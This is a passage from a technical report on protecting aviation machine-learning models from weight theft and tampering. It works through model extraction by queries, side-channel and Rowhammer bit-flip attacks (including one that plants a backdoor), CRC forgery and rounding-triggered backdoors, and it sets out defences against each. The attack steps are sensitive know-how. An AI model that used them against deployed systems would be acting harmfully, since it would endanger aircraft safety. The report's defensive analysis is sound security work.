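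### Copying from the developer

To steal a model's weights, an outsider needs a way into the developer's network and an account that can read the weights. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal weights. Many rely on ordinary problems such as unpatched software, stolen passwords, configuration mistakes and spare copies in less secure places. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

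An insider already has access to the model, perhaps because they prune or test it. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An outsider can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired.

RAND expected the size of language models whose weights fill terabytes to make theft easier to notice or prevent. Avionics models are far smaller. If a company limited its outgoing connection to about 32 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte would take a year, but copying the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which total about 3 MB, would take a minute and a half. An insider could also carry the networks out on almost any storage device.

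Airborne and ground models are equally exposed while the developer holds them. After delivery, the conflict tool's weights stay in a few guarded control centres, where a thief would need administrator access. The landing aid's weights are in every aircraft that uses it and may remain on the maintenance laptops used to load them.

### Removed and second-hand equipment

Operators remove avionics units for repair and sell them when an aircraft retires. A buyer can open a unit at leisure, and if the weights are stored unencrypted, copying the memory may be enough to steal them. The buyer can also run the unit on a bench, feed it chosen inputs and take measurements from its chip. Documented thefts of a model from second-hand avionics are hard to find, but airborne systems are more exposed to this route than ground systems because equipment leaves a control centre less often. Discarded disks and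 spare servers from control centres still create the same problem.

### Solving a small model with 21 queries

In an oracle attack, the attacker sends the model chosen inputs and studies its outputs. The simplest target is a logistic model, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the sum to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b))

With 20 inputs, there are 21 unknown numbers. An attacker who sees the exact probability can reverse the conversion:

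ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

Each query gives one linear equation, so 21 independent queries are enough. The easiest way is to set every input to 0, which gives b, and then set one input at a time to 1 while the others stay at 0. If the first query returns 0.2689, b is −1. If setting x₁ to 1 returns 0.6225, then w₁ + b = 0.5, so w₁ is 1.5. Nineteen more queries give the remaining weights.

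Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places changes the estimate of w₁ only slightly, to 1.48. The effect is larger for probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, 0.998 becomes 1.00, for which the formula has no finite answer.

If the model returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker can look for inputs at which the answer changes. Halving an interval 20 times locates such a point to within about a millionth of the interval's length. Twenty suitable points determine the boundary between "yes" and "no", so about 400 queries are enough. The attacker learns the proportions of the weights but not their overall size, because doubling every weight and b doesn't change any answer.

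### Why larger networks are harder

In a network whose neurons replace negative values with zero, such as an ACAS Xu network, the output bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker searches for these bends, works out which ones belong to the same neuron, and uses them to calculate that neuron's weights, except for their sign. The attacker has to find the sign separately before starting on the next layer. Errors in one layer make the next harder to recover, and the attacker may find no bend for a neuron that rarely switches.

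Stealing a model's weights is easier when the attacker sees the network's raw numerical outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an attack on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights.

Progress has been slower and the claims more disputed for attacks that see only the model's final label. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, took several hours on one processor core to extract a network with 100,000 weights, but their method's running time grows exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents a faster method and reports extracting nearly a million weights. However, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient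 Sign Recovery* that its tests on trained networks found the signs by using the network's internal states, which a real attacker would not have. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) adds that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and that finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

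Ito and colleagues believe theirs is the first end-to-end attack to extract trained networks of this kind using only the labels they output. The networks they attacked classified small pictures of digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for four layers and 106 billion for six. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

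The landing aid would take about 17 years to answer 5.3 billion queries at ten pictures a second. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's design and can submit any numbers as inputs, and that the network calculates with high precision. A quantised camera network does not fit these assumptions well. An ACAS Xu network is closer to the networks in the experiment, although it has 300 hidden neurons rather than 64 or 96.

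An attacker who needs only an imitation of a model can train a new one on the original's answers, probably with far fewer queries than extracting the exact weights would take. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of both methods was very uncertain.

To steal a model through queries, an attacker has to control the inputs and see the outputs. Someone who broadcasts false aircraft positions controls some of the conflict tool's inputs but cannot see the controller's screen. The ground systems most exposed to queries are online services, such as one that predicts part failures for airlines, because any customer can query them. To query the landing aid, the attacker would need a unit to run on a test bench.

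### Measuring the chip

A chip's power use and electromagnetic field depend slightly on how many bits change inside it. An attacker close to the chip can use this to work out the weights without reading the memory. The chip adds up a neuron's inputs one product at a time:

z_{i+1} = z_i + w_i x_i

Suppose the running sum is 5 (0101 in binary) and the next input is 1. A weight of 2 makes the sum 7 (0111), which changes one bit. A weight of 3 makes it 8 (1000), which changes three bits. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs, takes a measurement each time, and predicts the bit changes for every possible weight. The weight whose predictions best match the measurements is probably the right one. The attacker then knows the new sum and can move on to the next weight.

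Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this method on Nvidia's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers for devices such as drones and cameras. They assumed that the attacker could open the device, place a probe near the chip and learn the network's design. Collecting measurements took one day on the Orin Nano and ten days on the Jetson Nano, which required about 15 million measurements according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). Calculating each weight then took five or six minutes. At that rate, one machine would need more than nine years to calculate a million weights, although many machines could share the work. Nvidia advised users to prevent physical access, but an avionics maker cannot do this for a unit that has been resold second-hand.

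In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) improved the method by modelling many parallel calculations together. They needed at most a few hundred thousand measurements for a typical weight, compared with millions in *BarraCUDA*. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on an Orin Nano, using inputs chosen to isolate one weight at a time.

The same team measured a desktop graphics card from a metre away, through glass. For each of three groups of eight weights, they assumed that the attacker already knew seven, and they tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million measurements, the correct value ranked first in one group, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The researchers do not consider this practical yet. An attacker targeting the conflict tool would therefore still have to get very close to the computers.

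Recovering a whole network is much harder than recovering its first layer. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from an embedded device. They simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Measurements needed for an equally accurate copy |
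|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 200,000 were not enough |

By comparison, the simulation recovered the key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten measurements. A network's weights are harder to recover, partly because the data vary less in deeper layers, which makes different weights harder to tell apart. Rounding also hides information, because adding a small product to a large running sum may leave the stored number unchanged whatever the weight.

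Qaiss and colleagues then added noise at a level estimated from the *BarraCUDA* experiments. With 12.24 million measurements, they recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of a trained network and 1.7% in the second. These simulations used floating-point numbers, and the researchers suggest that integer arithmetic may be easier to attack. If the developer quantised the landing aid's weights to integers, the results could understate the risk.

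### What a copy adds to an attack

A competitor would gain less from stolen avionics weights than from most stolen software, because an authority would also ask for evidence about the data and training. The safety concern is that an attacker can use a copy to design evasion attacks in private. For example, the slow search by Kashyap and colleagues for misleading ACAS Xu inputs required all the weights. An attacker could make thousands of attempts on the copy and use only one that worked. They could also run ordinary approach pictures through a copy of the landing aid to find airports or lighting conditions where it makes mistakes even when nobody interferes.

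Even an imperfect copy is useful to an attacker if inputs designed to mislead it also mislead the original, which researchers call transfer. Qaiss and colleagues tested this on a model that classifies small photographs. They kept the layers they had extracted, retrained the others until the copy was nearly as accurate as the original, and used the copy to design small pixel changes. The fewer layers they had extracted, the less often the altered photographs misled the original, and the success rate fell towards that of a model trained without any stolen weights.

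This matters for the landing aid because its developer started from a public pretrained model. If the early layers remain unchanged, an attacker can download them from the public model instead of stealing them.

Stealing the weights may also help an attacker little if the attack transfers well from another model. In the aerial-camera experiments described earlier, printed patches were almost as effective when the attacker did not know the detector's internals. Similar comparisons for runway images or flight paths are hard to find, so it is unclear how much keeping the weights secret would protect either example system.

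### Should safety depend on secrecy?

Some engineers would object that a certified system should be safe even if its design is public. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

The rule makes sense for aviation because every aircraft in a fleet uses the same weights for years, so a developer should expect them to leak eventually. A developer can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing leaked weights means training and certifying a new model, which may have the same weaknesses if the training data are similar. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from examining a model and reporting its faults. Researchers found errors in the ACAS Xu networks because they could obtain the networks.

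A neural network has no equivalent of the secret key that allows a cipher to be published safely, and nobody can yet prove that a network as large as the landing aid's will resist every altered input. Publishing the weights would make attacks easier without making the model more robust. The safety assessment should therefore assume that the attacker has the weights and rely on the pilot's view, independent sensors and the fallback. The developer should still protect the weights, because this makes an attack slower and more expensive.

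### Encryption and keys

The developer can encrypt the weights before they leave its network, so that a thief who copies the file from a maintenance laptop or a network link cannot read it. The equipment keeps the key in a security chip or a protected part of the processor, and decrypts the weights at startup. Other software can use the key through the protected hardware but cannot read it. If the key were stored in the same memory as the weights, a thief could copy both and decrypt the weights.

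Each unit should have its own key, so that a key stolen from one unit cannot decrypt an update made for another. Separate keys do not limit the damage if someone extracts the decrypted weights from one unit, because every unit runs the same model.

On many embedded computers, the decrypted weights are stored in separate memory chips while the model runs. Some processors keep this memory encrypted and decrypt data only inside the processor, which prevents an attacker from reading the weights from the memory chips or the wires between them and the processor. An attacker may still be able to infer the weights by measuring the processor's power use or electromagnetic emissions, because it calculates with the decrypted weights.

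Masking makes those measurements less useful. The processor splits each weight into a random number r and a remainder, multiplies the input by each part separately and adds the results:

rx + (w − r)x = wx

Masking splits each weight into two parts using a random number that changes every time, so measuring either part alone does not reveal the weight. Shuffling performs the model's multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which measurement belongs to which weight. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues expect both methods to hinder attackers significantly. They also say that metal shielding would stop leakage at a distance, but it is less useful against someone who can open the case. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) covers adding protection to existing Edge TPUs, which are small chips for running models. Retrofitting matters in aviation because installed hardware is expensive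 to replace.

### Query limits and retired units

An online service can limit the number of queries from each customer. At 10,000 a day, one customer would need more than 1,400 years to make 5.3 billion queries, though an attacker could use many accounts. The limit would not protect the logistic model, which can be stolen with only 21 queries.

The landing aid cannot reject pictures during an approach, so its developer should instead limit the detail in its outputs. For example, the maintenance port should not give more precise positions than the display needs. The uncertainty estimate would also help an attacker study the model, but it is harder to withhold because the system needs it to warn the pilot.

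When an operator retires a unit, it can make the encrypted weights unreadable by erasing the key, even if parts of the encrypted file remain in memory. If a fault prevents the unit from erasing its key, the repair shop has to destroy the storage. Neither method protects the weights in a stolen unit, or in one sold for further use, since the buyer needs a working model.

### What the protections cost

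Published measurements of how much these protections slow certified avionics are hard to find. Decrypting the weights at start-up should take little time. At an assumed 10 MB a second, a 3 MB model would take 0.3 seconds and a 100 MB model 10 seconds. Memory encryption adds a delay whenever the processor fetches weights from memory, and masking at least doubles the multiplications. The developer must include both when testing the inference model's speed, because adding them later would reopen the qualification.

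Encryption also adds software that must be certified and a new way for the system to fail. A lost key would make the landing aid unavailable, which a pilot can tolerate in good visibility. An error in the key service could disable the conflict tool in several control centres at once. Repair shops need a secure way to load keys into replacement units, and an aircraft may have to wait if a shop cannot reach the service that supplies the keys.

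### Which of RAND's security levels suits an avionics supplier?

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a company's defences should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, multifactor login, software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, a key management system, external security reviews |
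| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, processors that protect data in use |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Defences against attackers years ahead of public research |

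Later publications extend these levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for the top level, beginning with those that take years to plan, such as new buildings and hardware. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to protect knowledge of how models are designed, which an employee can give away in a short conversation.

RAND intended its levels for developers of the most capable AI models. The levels do not cover tampering, which is a greater danger than theft in aviation. They are also separate from aviation's security assurance levels, despite the similar abbreviation.

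SL2 across the company and SL3 controls around the weights and keys seem proportionate for the landing aid's supplier. SL2 alone does not cover insiders, who could easily take a weights file this small. SL4 would be hard to justify for an advisory system at DAL C, because a state agency that could not break into the supplier's network could buy a used unit instead.

The conflict tool's supplier has a better case for meeting SL3 in full, since the tool's weights should never reach the second-hand market. The control centres would need equivalent protection, or a thief would steal the weights from them instead. If a developer later connected a model to an autopilot, it would still do more good to spend money first on making the aircraft safe against an attacker who already has the weights than on meeting SL4.

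## How can weights be altered after training, and how can alteration be prevented or detected?

After developers train and sign a model, the weights still have to reach an aircraft or a control centre. Several companies handle the file on the way, and the equipment copies it into working memory at each start-up. An attacker who changes the weights at any of these points leaves no trace in the training records.

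### The route to the equipment

The landing aid's developer converts the weights to run on the chip in the aircraft, and the avionics supplier packages them as a software part. The operator keeps the part on a ground server until a mechanic copies it to a maintenance laptop and loads it onto the aircraft in the hangar. The conflict tool's supplier converts the weights and sends them over a network link to servers in a control centre, or to a data centre that runs the tool for several control centres.

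| Stage | How an attacker could change the weights | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's store | Replace the file after training | The signature made at the end of training |
| Conversion | Tamper with the conversion program | A second conversion on a separate computer |
| Supplier's release | Swap the file before the supplier signs the part | The hash that the developer recorded after conversion |
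| Operator's ground server | Replace the stored part | The supplier's signature |
| Maintenance laptop | Disable the signature check, or change the part after it | A signature check inside the aircraft unit |
| Aircraft unit | Rewrite the storage, or change bits in memory | Checks at start-up and during operation |
| Control centre or data centre | Use an administrator's account to replace the model, or run a hostile program on the same server | Signature checks, and logs that the administrator cannot edit |

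### Conversion for the target chip

A conversion program merges some of the network's layers, quantises the weights and arranges them in the order the chip needs. The signature on the original file does not cover the converted file, so someone who has tampered with the program can put any weights they like into the converted file.

Even a conversion program that nobody has tampered with can activate a change that an attacker prepared earlier. Suppose the program rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1, so that 0.149 becomes 0.1 and 0.151 becomes 0.2. If a neuron has 1,000 identical weights of either value and every input is 1, its sum is 149 or 151 before conversion, and 100 or 200 afterwards. An attacker who controlled the training could place weights just above or below the rounding points, so that the model behaved well until someone converted it. The developer therefore has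 to repeat the security tests on the converted model. Published attempts to attack an avionics model this way are hard to find.

Conversion is much easier to repeat than training because it usually involves few random choices and takes far less time. A second team can run its own copy of the conversion program on another computer and compare the two output files bit by bit. The team needs the same settings and sample pictures, since many conversion programs use samples to choose the rounding scale for each layer.

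The two teams' files can still match if both teams downloaded the same malicious release of the program. To check for this, the developer can run the original and converted models on a large set of pictures and compare their answers. Rounding causes small differences on most pictures, so a large difference on a few needs investigating. Like an accuracy test, this comparison can miss a backdoor.

### How operators sign and load aircraft software

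Airlines control software much as they control hardware. In ARINC, a series of industry standards for avionics, *Loadable Software Part Definition Format* describes software as an aircraft part, and *Loadable Software Standards* (2019), also known as ARINC 665, sets out how suppliers number, label and format such parts. Anyone can read the standards' scopes and contents lists, but the full documents are for sale. The most detailed free account of how the security standards fit together is the Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Software Cybersecurity Recommendations* (2022).

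The current edition of the signing standard, ARINC 835, is *Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures* (2025). It covers signatures that protect a part regardless of which disk or network carries it. The contents list of the 2014 edition has separate chapters for Airbus and Boeing aircraft because the two manufacturers use different procedures. A supplier can instead follow ARINC 827 by packing the part into an electronic "crate" and signing the contents. The crate was meant for a transfer between two points, so it protects the part all the way to the aircraft only if everyone on the route keeps its contents and security file intact for a final check.

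The last device on the route is the data loader, which may be a portable unit or part of the aircraft. ARINC 645-1, *Common Terminology and Functions for Software Distribution and Loading* (2021), sets security requirements for loaders. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, a compliant loader resists tampering, keeps security logs and can verify signatures. Aerospace Innovations reports that Teledyne's PMAT XS, for example, checks signatures when it imports a part and again before loading. ARINC 649 (2025), which has the same title as ARINC 645-1, also covers distribution, loading and integrity checks.

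The association recommends that the supplier sign the part, that each company verify the signature on receipt, and that the loader always verify it just before loading. The final check matters because parts may be stored for a long time in an airline's software vault, the server that holds them. Patmore, who described Delta's practice in Aviation Week's *Safety Measures To Secure Field-Loadable Software*, called the vault one of the more vulnerable areas.

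A loader also needs an up-to-date list of revoked certificates. If a maintenance laptop updates its list once a month, it could accept tampered parts signed with a supplier's stolen private key for up to a month after the supplier reports the theft. The association lets operators decide how old a list may be. Certificates also expire, but a trusted timestamp can show that the supplier signed a part while the certificate was still valid.

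These recommendations leave several openings:

- Some software already in use has no signature. The association wants companies to sign it before the next load, and Boeing's method lets operators do this themselves. An operator's signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before the operator signed.
- The recommendations apply to large aeroplanes, large helicopters, engines and propellers. Extending them to other aircraft needs the agreement of the relevant industry bodies, so the landing aid, on its small aircraft, is not automatically covered.
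- An intruder can bring an old loader that checks no signatures. The association wants the industry to retire such loaders, but the stronger protection is for the aircraft unit to verify the signature itself.

Altering weights may not require physical access to the aircraft. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Software Distribution Security White Paper* (2020) notes that the definition of "e-enabled" aircraft includes the ability to reprogram flight-critical components by data transfer, including wireless transfer.

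Public descriptions of how air traffic suppliers sign and load models are harder to find. The conflict tool's supplier could use a general format for signing models, such as OpenSSF's, and have the server verify the signature before installing a new version. But someone with an administrator's account could replace both the model and the program that checks it.

### Are weights software, configuration or data?

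The classification affects who may change the weights and what approval they need. It makes little difference to tamper protection on aircraft, because the association counts aviation databases as software and recommends signing both.

Whether weights count as a database matters for approval. ARINC's *Guidance for the Management of Field Loadable Software* (2017) defines "aircraft support data", and ARINC has a separate guide to managing it. Airlines load new navigation databases every 28 days without reapproval of the equipment that uses them. If weights counted as a database, a company could change what a model does in the same way, without reapproval.

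The closest fit for a neural network's weights is probably the "parameter data item" in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. This is data that changes how a program behaves without changing its executable code, and it has the same assurance level as the software that uses it. Public rulings that apply this category to weights are hard to find.

Treating weights as an ordinary configuration file would be the least secure choice, because administrators expect to edit such files on a working system, and an installer may verify the program but skip its settings folder. The conflict tool's supplier should therefore include the weights in the signed package. If it distributes them separately from the program, the program should also check that it has the right version of the weights, since an old file with a valid signature may be wrong for a new program.

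### Why a checksum does not stop an attacker

Aircraft software parts have long carried a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a number that a loader recalculates to detect accidental corruption. A 32-bit CRC has 2³² possible values, so a randomly corrupted file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. Standard 32-bit CRCs also detect every error confined to a run of 32 bits.

An attacker can do much better than chance because a CRC is linear. A simpler checksum shows the weakness. It combines three four-bit weights with XOR (⊕), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ:

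0101 ⊕ 0011 ⊕ 1000 = 1110

If the attacker changes the first weight to 1101, the result becomes 0110. Changing the last weight to 0000 brings back the original value:

1101 ⊕ 0011 ⊕ 0000 = 1110

A CRC mixes the bits more thoroughly, but it has the same property. For a file m of fixed length, a change d alters the checksum by an amount C(d) that does not depend on the rest of the file:

CRC(m ⊕ d) = CRC(m) ⊕ C(d)

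The attacker makes the desired change d, then cancels its effect on the checksum with a second change e elsewhere in the file, chosen so that C(e) = C(d). Finding e means solving 32 linear equations, one for each bit of the checksum, and 32 adjacent bits of unused space always provide a solution. Without unused space, the attacker can adjust the lowest bits of a few dozen weights, which hardly affects the model. The altered file then passes the check every time. With a longer CRC, the attacker only has to adjust more bits.

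A digital signature over the cryptographic hash of the weights makes alteration detectable as long as the private key stays secret, because nobody knows a practical way to alter the weights and keep the same hash.

### Attacks that flip a few bits

A signature check at loading does not protect the copy of the weights that the equipment then holds in working memory. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that overwrites weights in that memory, and some attacks need to change only a few bits.

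Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, introduced the method for quantised networks. An 8-bit weight is a whole number multiplied by a scale Δ:

w = Δ(−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + b₀)

Each b is 0 or 1. Flipping the first bit of 5 (00000101) turns it into −123 (10000101), so changing one bit can reverse a weight's sign and greatly increase its magnitude.

Most bits matter far less, so the researchers wrote a program to find the damaging ones:

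1. Calculate from the gradient which bit in each layer would increase the model's error most.
2. Flip that bit in one layer, measure the error and restore the bit. Do the same for every other layer.
3. Keep the single flip that caused the largest error, and start again.

Rakin and colleagues cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million. That is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also found that floating-point weights are much more fragile, since flipping one exponent bit in a random weight could ruin the network. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight changes it from 0.5 to 32,768.

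That work dealt with choosing which bits to flip. To flip them in a real chip, researchers use Rowhammer, an effect in DRAM, the usual kind of working memory. DRAM stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. A program that rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until some bits change.

The attacker can flip only bits stored in vulnerable memory cells. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a figure of 0.05% for the share of cells that are vulnerable, and their positions differ between chips. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore used a map of the victim's vulnerable cells and skipped any bit that the memory could not flip.

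In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) extended the Rowhammer attack to discrete graphics cards, on which many large models run. They found only eight bit flips in the parts of an Nvidia RTX A6000 that they tested, but a single flip was enough to lower the accuracy of five image models by 56% to 80%.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to take control of the graphics card's memory tables, and then of the whole computer. They also reduced a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing one branch in the library code that runs models on the card. The weights were unchanged, so checking them alone would not reveal the attack.

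Both attacks assumed that error correction was off. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more flips and succeeded with it on.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, error correction off | Error correction during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 | Off | Large loss of accuracy |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 | Off | Control of the card and the computer |
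| *GPUThor* | 114,488 | On | Crashes, and control of the computer |

Attackers may not need to know the weights either. Quantised networks usually keep a few numbers at higher precision, such as the biases, the constants added to a neuron's sum. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) compared random flips in typical groups of biases and of 8-bit weights. In six image and sound networks, flips in the biases had 65 to 12,000 times the effect on the output, measured as a squared change. The attack requires knowing only the network's design and works with a flip in any bit of the higher-precision numbers. On a real computer, it typically reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 96% to 21%, and that of four other networks to about the level of guessing.

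Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, used bit flips to install a backdoor, which is harder to notice than damage that makes a model useless. Their target was an Intel chip whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. The attacking program paused the model's software after the software had prepared the weights but before it processed its first picture, flipped the chosen bits, and then let the software continue. A signature check before the pause would not have detected the change. Across six tests, the trigger worked on 88.9% of pictures on average, while accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 86.3%.

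### Does avionics give an attacker the necessary access?

Each of these Rowhammer attacks requires the attacker to run a program on the same computer as the model. The attack by Wang and colleagues also requires permission to read the model file and a way to pause the model's software.

Rowhammer is a minor threat to an avionics unit that runs only the landing aid. Avionics units normally run only the software that mechanics have loaded, and they have no accounts for outside users. Someone who could install a hostile program on the landing aid could usually install different weights instead, which would be simpler and more precise.

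In integrated modular avionics, one computer runs functions from several suppliers. Its operating system keeps their memory apart, but their data may still sit in neighbouring rows on the memory chip. A hostile function could therefore in principle disturb another supplier's weights, but the attacker would first have to get it through certification, signing and loading. Published demonstrations of this attack on certified avionics are hard to find.

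The first study of Rowhammer, in 2014, found the effect in 110 of 129 memory modules, according to *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*. Designers should not assume that avionics memory is immune, because the industry also uses ordinary commercial chips, which are the subject of *Commercial Off-the-Shelf Airborne Electronic Hardware Assurance Methods* (Mutuel, Brindejonc and Dervin, 2017).

The conflict tool is more exposed if it runs in a data centre where other customers use the same graphics card. Giving the tool its own computers removes those customers, but *GPUBreach* works from any ordinary program with access to the card, which could include a compromised monitoring tool.

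*Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* reports no known use of Rowhammer outside academic research. An air traffic supplier should therefore deal with stolen administrator accounts and unsigned updates before spending heavily on Rowhammer defenses.

### Radiation and error-correcting memory

Avionics designers already expect some stored bits to flip by accident. Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce neutrons that can flip a bit, and an aircraft at cruising altitude is exposed to a few hundred times as many neutrons as a computer at sea level.

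Radiation flips bits at random, so most flips do little harm, whereas an attacker would aim for the sensitive high-precision numbers. In the networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, these numbers made up between 0.2% and 9.7% of the stored bits.

Error-correcting memory adds extra bits to each word of data. The usual type corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two, but three can cause a wrong correction. It works well against radiation because random flips rarely hit the same word. If one word in a memory of a million already contains an error, the chance that the next random flip hits that word is one in a million. Designers reduce the risk further by having the equipment regularly read the whole memory and write back corrected values, so that single errors do not accumulate.

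Rowhammer can cause several bit flips in one word. In tests with error correction off, *GPUThor* found 387 cases of two flips in the same protected word and two cases of three. With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, which made the card unusable until it was reset. The card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, and the researchers used the corrupted data in that time to take control.

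Nvidia had recommended error correction as a defence against Rowhammer and issued a new security notice in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) says the notice also covers the company's systems-on-chip, which combine several processors on one chip. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls the resilience of the protections in newer DDR5 memory an open question.

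Error correction is still worthwhile because it stops weaker attacks and turns most of the remaining errors into visible failures. On graphics cards, it can reduce speed by up to 10% and use about 6% of memory, according to *GPUBreach*. Equipment can also count corrected errors, since a sudden increase in one area of memory may indicate hammering or a failing chip.

### Secure start-up

Secure boot prevents equipment from running software that someone has changed in storage. The processor first runs a small read-only program that contains a public key or its hash. This program verifies the next program's signature before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it, up to the model's software.

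The last step must include the weights, because a system that verifies only executable code will start normally with a tampered model. The program should also copy the weights into working memory and verify that copy. If it verifies the stored file and then reads it again, an attacker who controls the storage could supply a different file the second time.

Checking a model's hash at start-up adds little delay. A processor that hashes 200 MB a second would need half a second for a 100 MB model. However, start-up checks cannot detect a change made later, and a server in a control centre may run for months between restarts.

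### Checks during operation

Equipment can recalculate the hash of the weights while the model runs. Suppose the landing aid's processor can hash 200 MB a second but can spend only 5% of its time on this. One pass through 100 MB of weights then takes 10 seconds. If an attacker changes the first weights just after the program has read them, the program reads the altered values at the start of the next pass and reports the mismatch when that pass ends, almost 20 seconds after the change. At ten pictures a second, the model will have processed about 200 pictures by then. Storing a separate hash for each small block of weights roughly halves this delay, because the program can report a mismatch as soon as it finishes the altered block.

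A program that checks the weights by hashing them has to read the same copy that the model uses. On a server with a separate graphics card, for instance, the main computer may hold an intact copy while the card runs an altered one. The check should also cover the code that runs the model, since the attack in *GPUBreach* altered that code. An attacker who controls the whole computer can disable the check, so a separate security chip should hold the expected hashes and raise an alarm if the check's results stop arriving.

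A known-answer test checks the model's behaviour instead. The equipment periodically runs a stored picture through the model and compares the output with the expected one. Testing one picture a second would use a tenth of the landing aid's capacity. The test would quickly reveal the widespread damage that Abumandour and colleagues caused, but would probably miss a backdoor.

Another option is to compare the main model's answers with those of a smaller second model. Abumandour and colleagues tested such a defence. It flagged more than 96% of inputs after their attack but could not restore the correct answers. Keeping three copies of the sensitive high-precision numbers and taking a majority vote might repair some of the damage. For the networks they tested, the two extra copies would increase the model's memory use by 0.4% to 19%.

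### Read-only storage and redundant computers

A hardware switch can make the stored weights read-only except during maintenance, so an attacker who takes over the running software cannot change them permanently. The processor usually copies the weights into ordinary memory because running the model directly from storage would be too slow, and an attacker can still alter that copy. The main benefit of the switch is that the equipment can recover by reloading the weights from the protected copy.

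Two computers can also run the same model and compare answers. This works well against bit flips because vulnerable memory cells are in different places on each chip, so an attacker would struggle to cause the same error in both. The comparison does not help if both computers loaded the same tampered file.

Using different chips and separate conversion programs would protect against tampering in one conversion. But the two models would then round numbers differently, so the comparison would need some tolerance. If the landing aid allowed a difference of three pixels, an attacker who controlled one computer could shift its answer by up to about that much without triggering an alarm. A second computer would also be expensive for an advisory display that the pilot can ignore. The conflict tool probably already has a spare server, which could run the comparison.

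With only two computers, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. After a disagreement, the landing aid should raise its validity flag and reload its weights. The conflict tool should recheck the hashes on both servers and keep running on one that passes. If neither passes, controllers should fall back on the older alarm. Before reloading, the equipment should save the altered weights where it can, because reloading destroys the only copy and investigators will need it to tell a particle strike from an attack.

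## What do general aviation security rules require, and where do they fall short for machine learning?

Three layers of rules determine whether a developer has to adopt any of these protections. One covers the aircraft, another covers the companies that design, build and operate it, and the third consists of industry standards that describe how to show an authority that an aircraft complies. All three were written with conventional software and networks in mind, so they address some attacks on models much better than others.

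### Rules for the aircraft

EASA introduced formal cybersecurity rules for aircraft in 2020. CS 25.1319, part of its certification specifications for large aeroplanes, requires the manufacturer to protect equipment and networks against intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI) that could affect safety. The manufacturer must identify and assess the security risks, reduce them where necessary, and give operators instructions for maintaining the protections. A companion document, AMC 20-42, describes a way to show compliance that EASA accepts.

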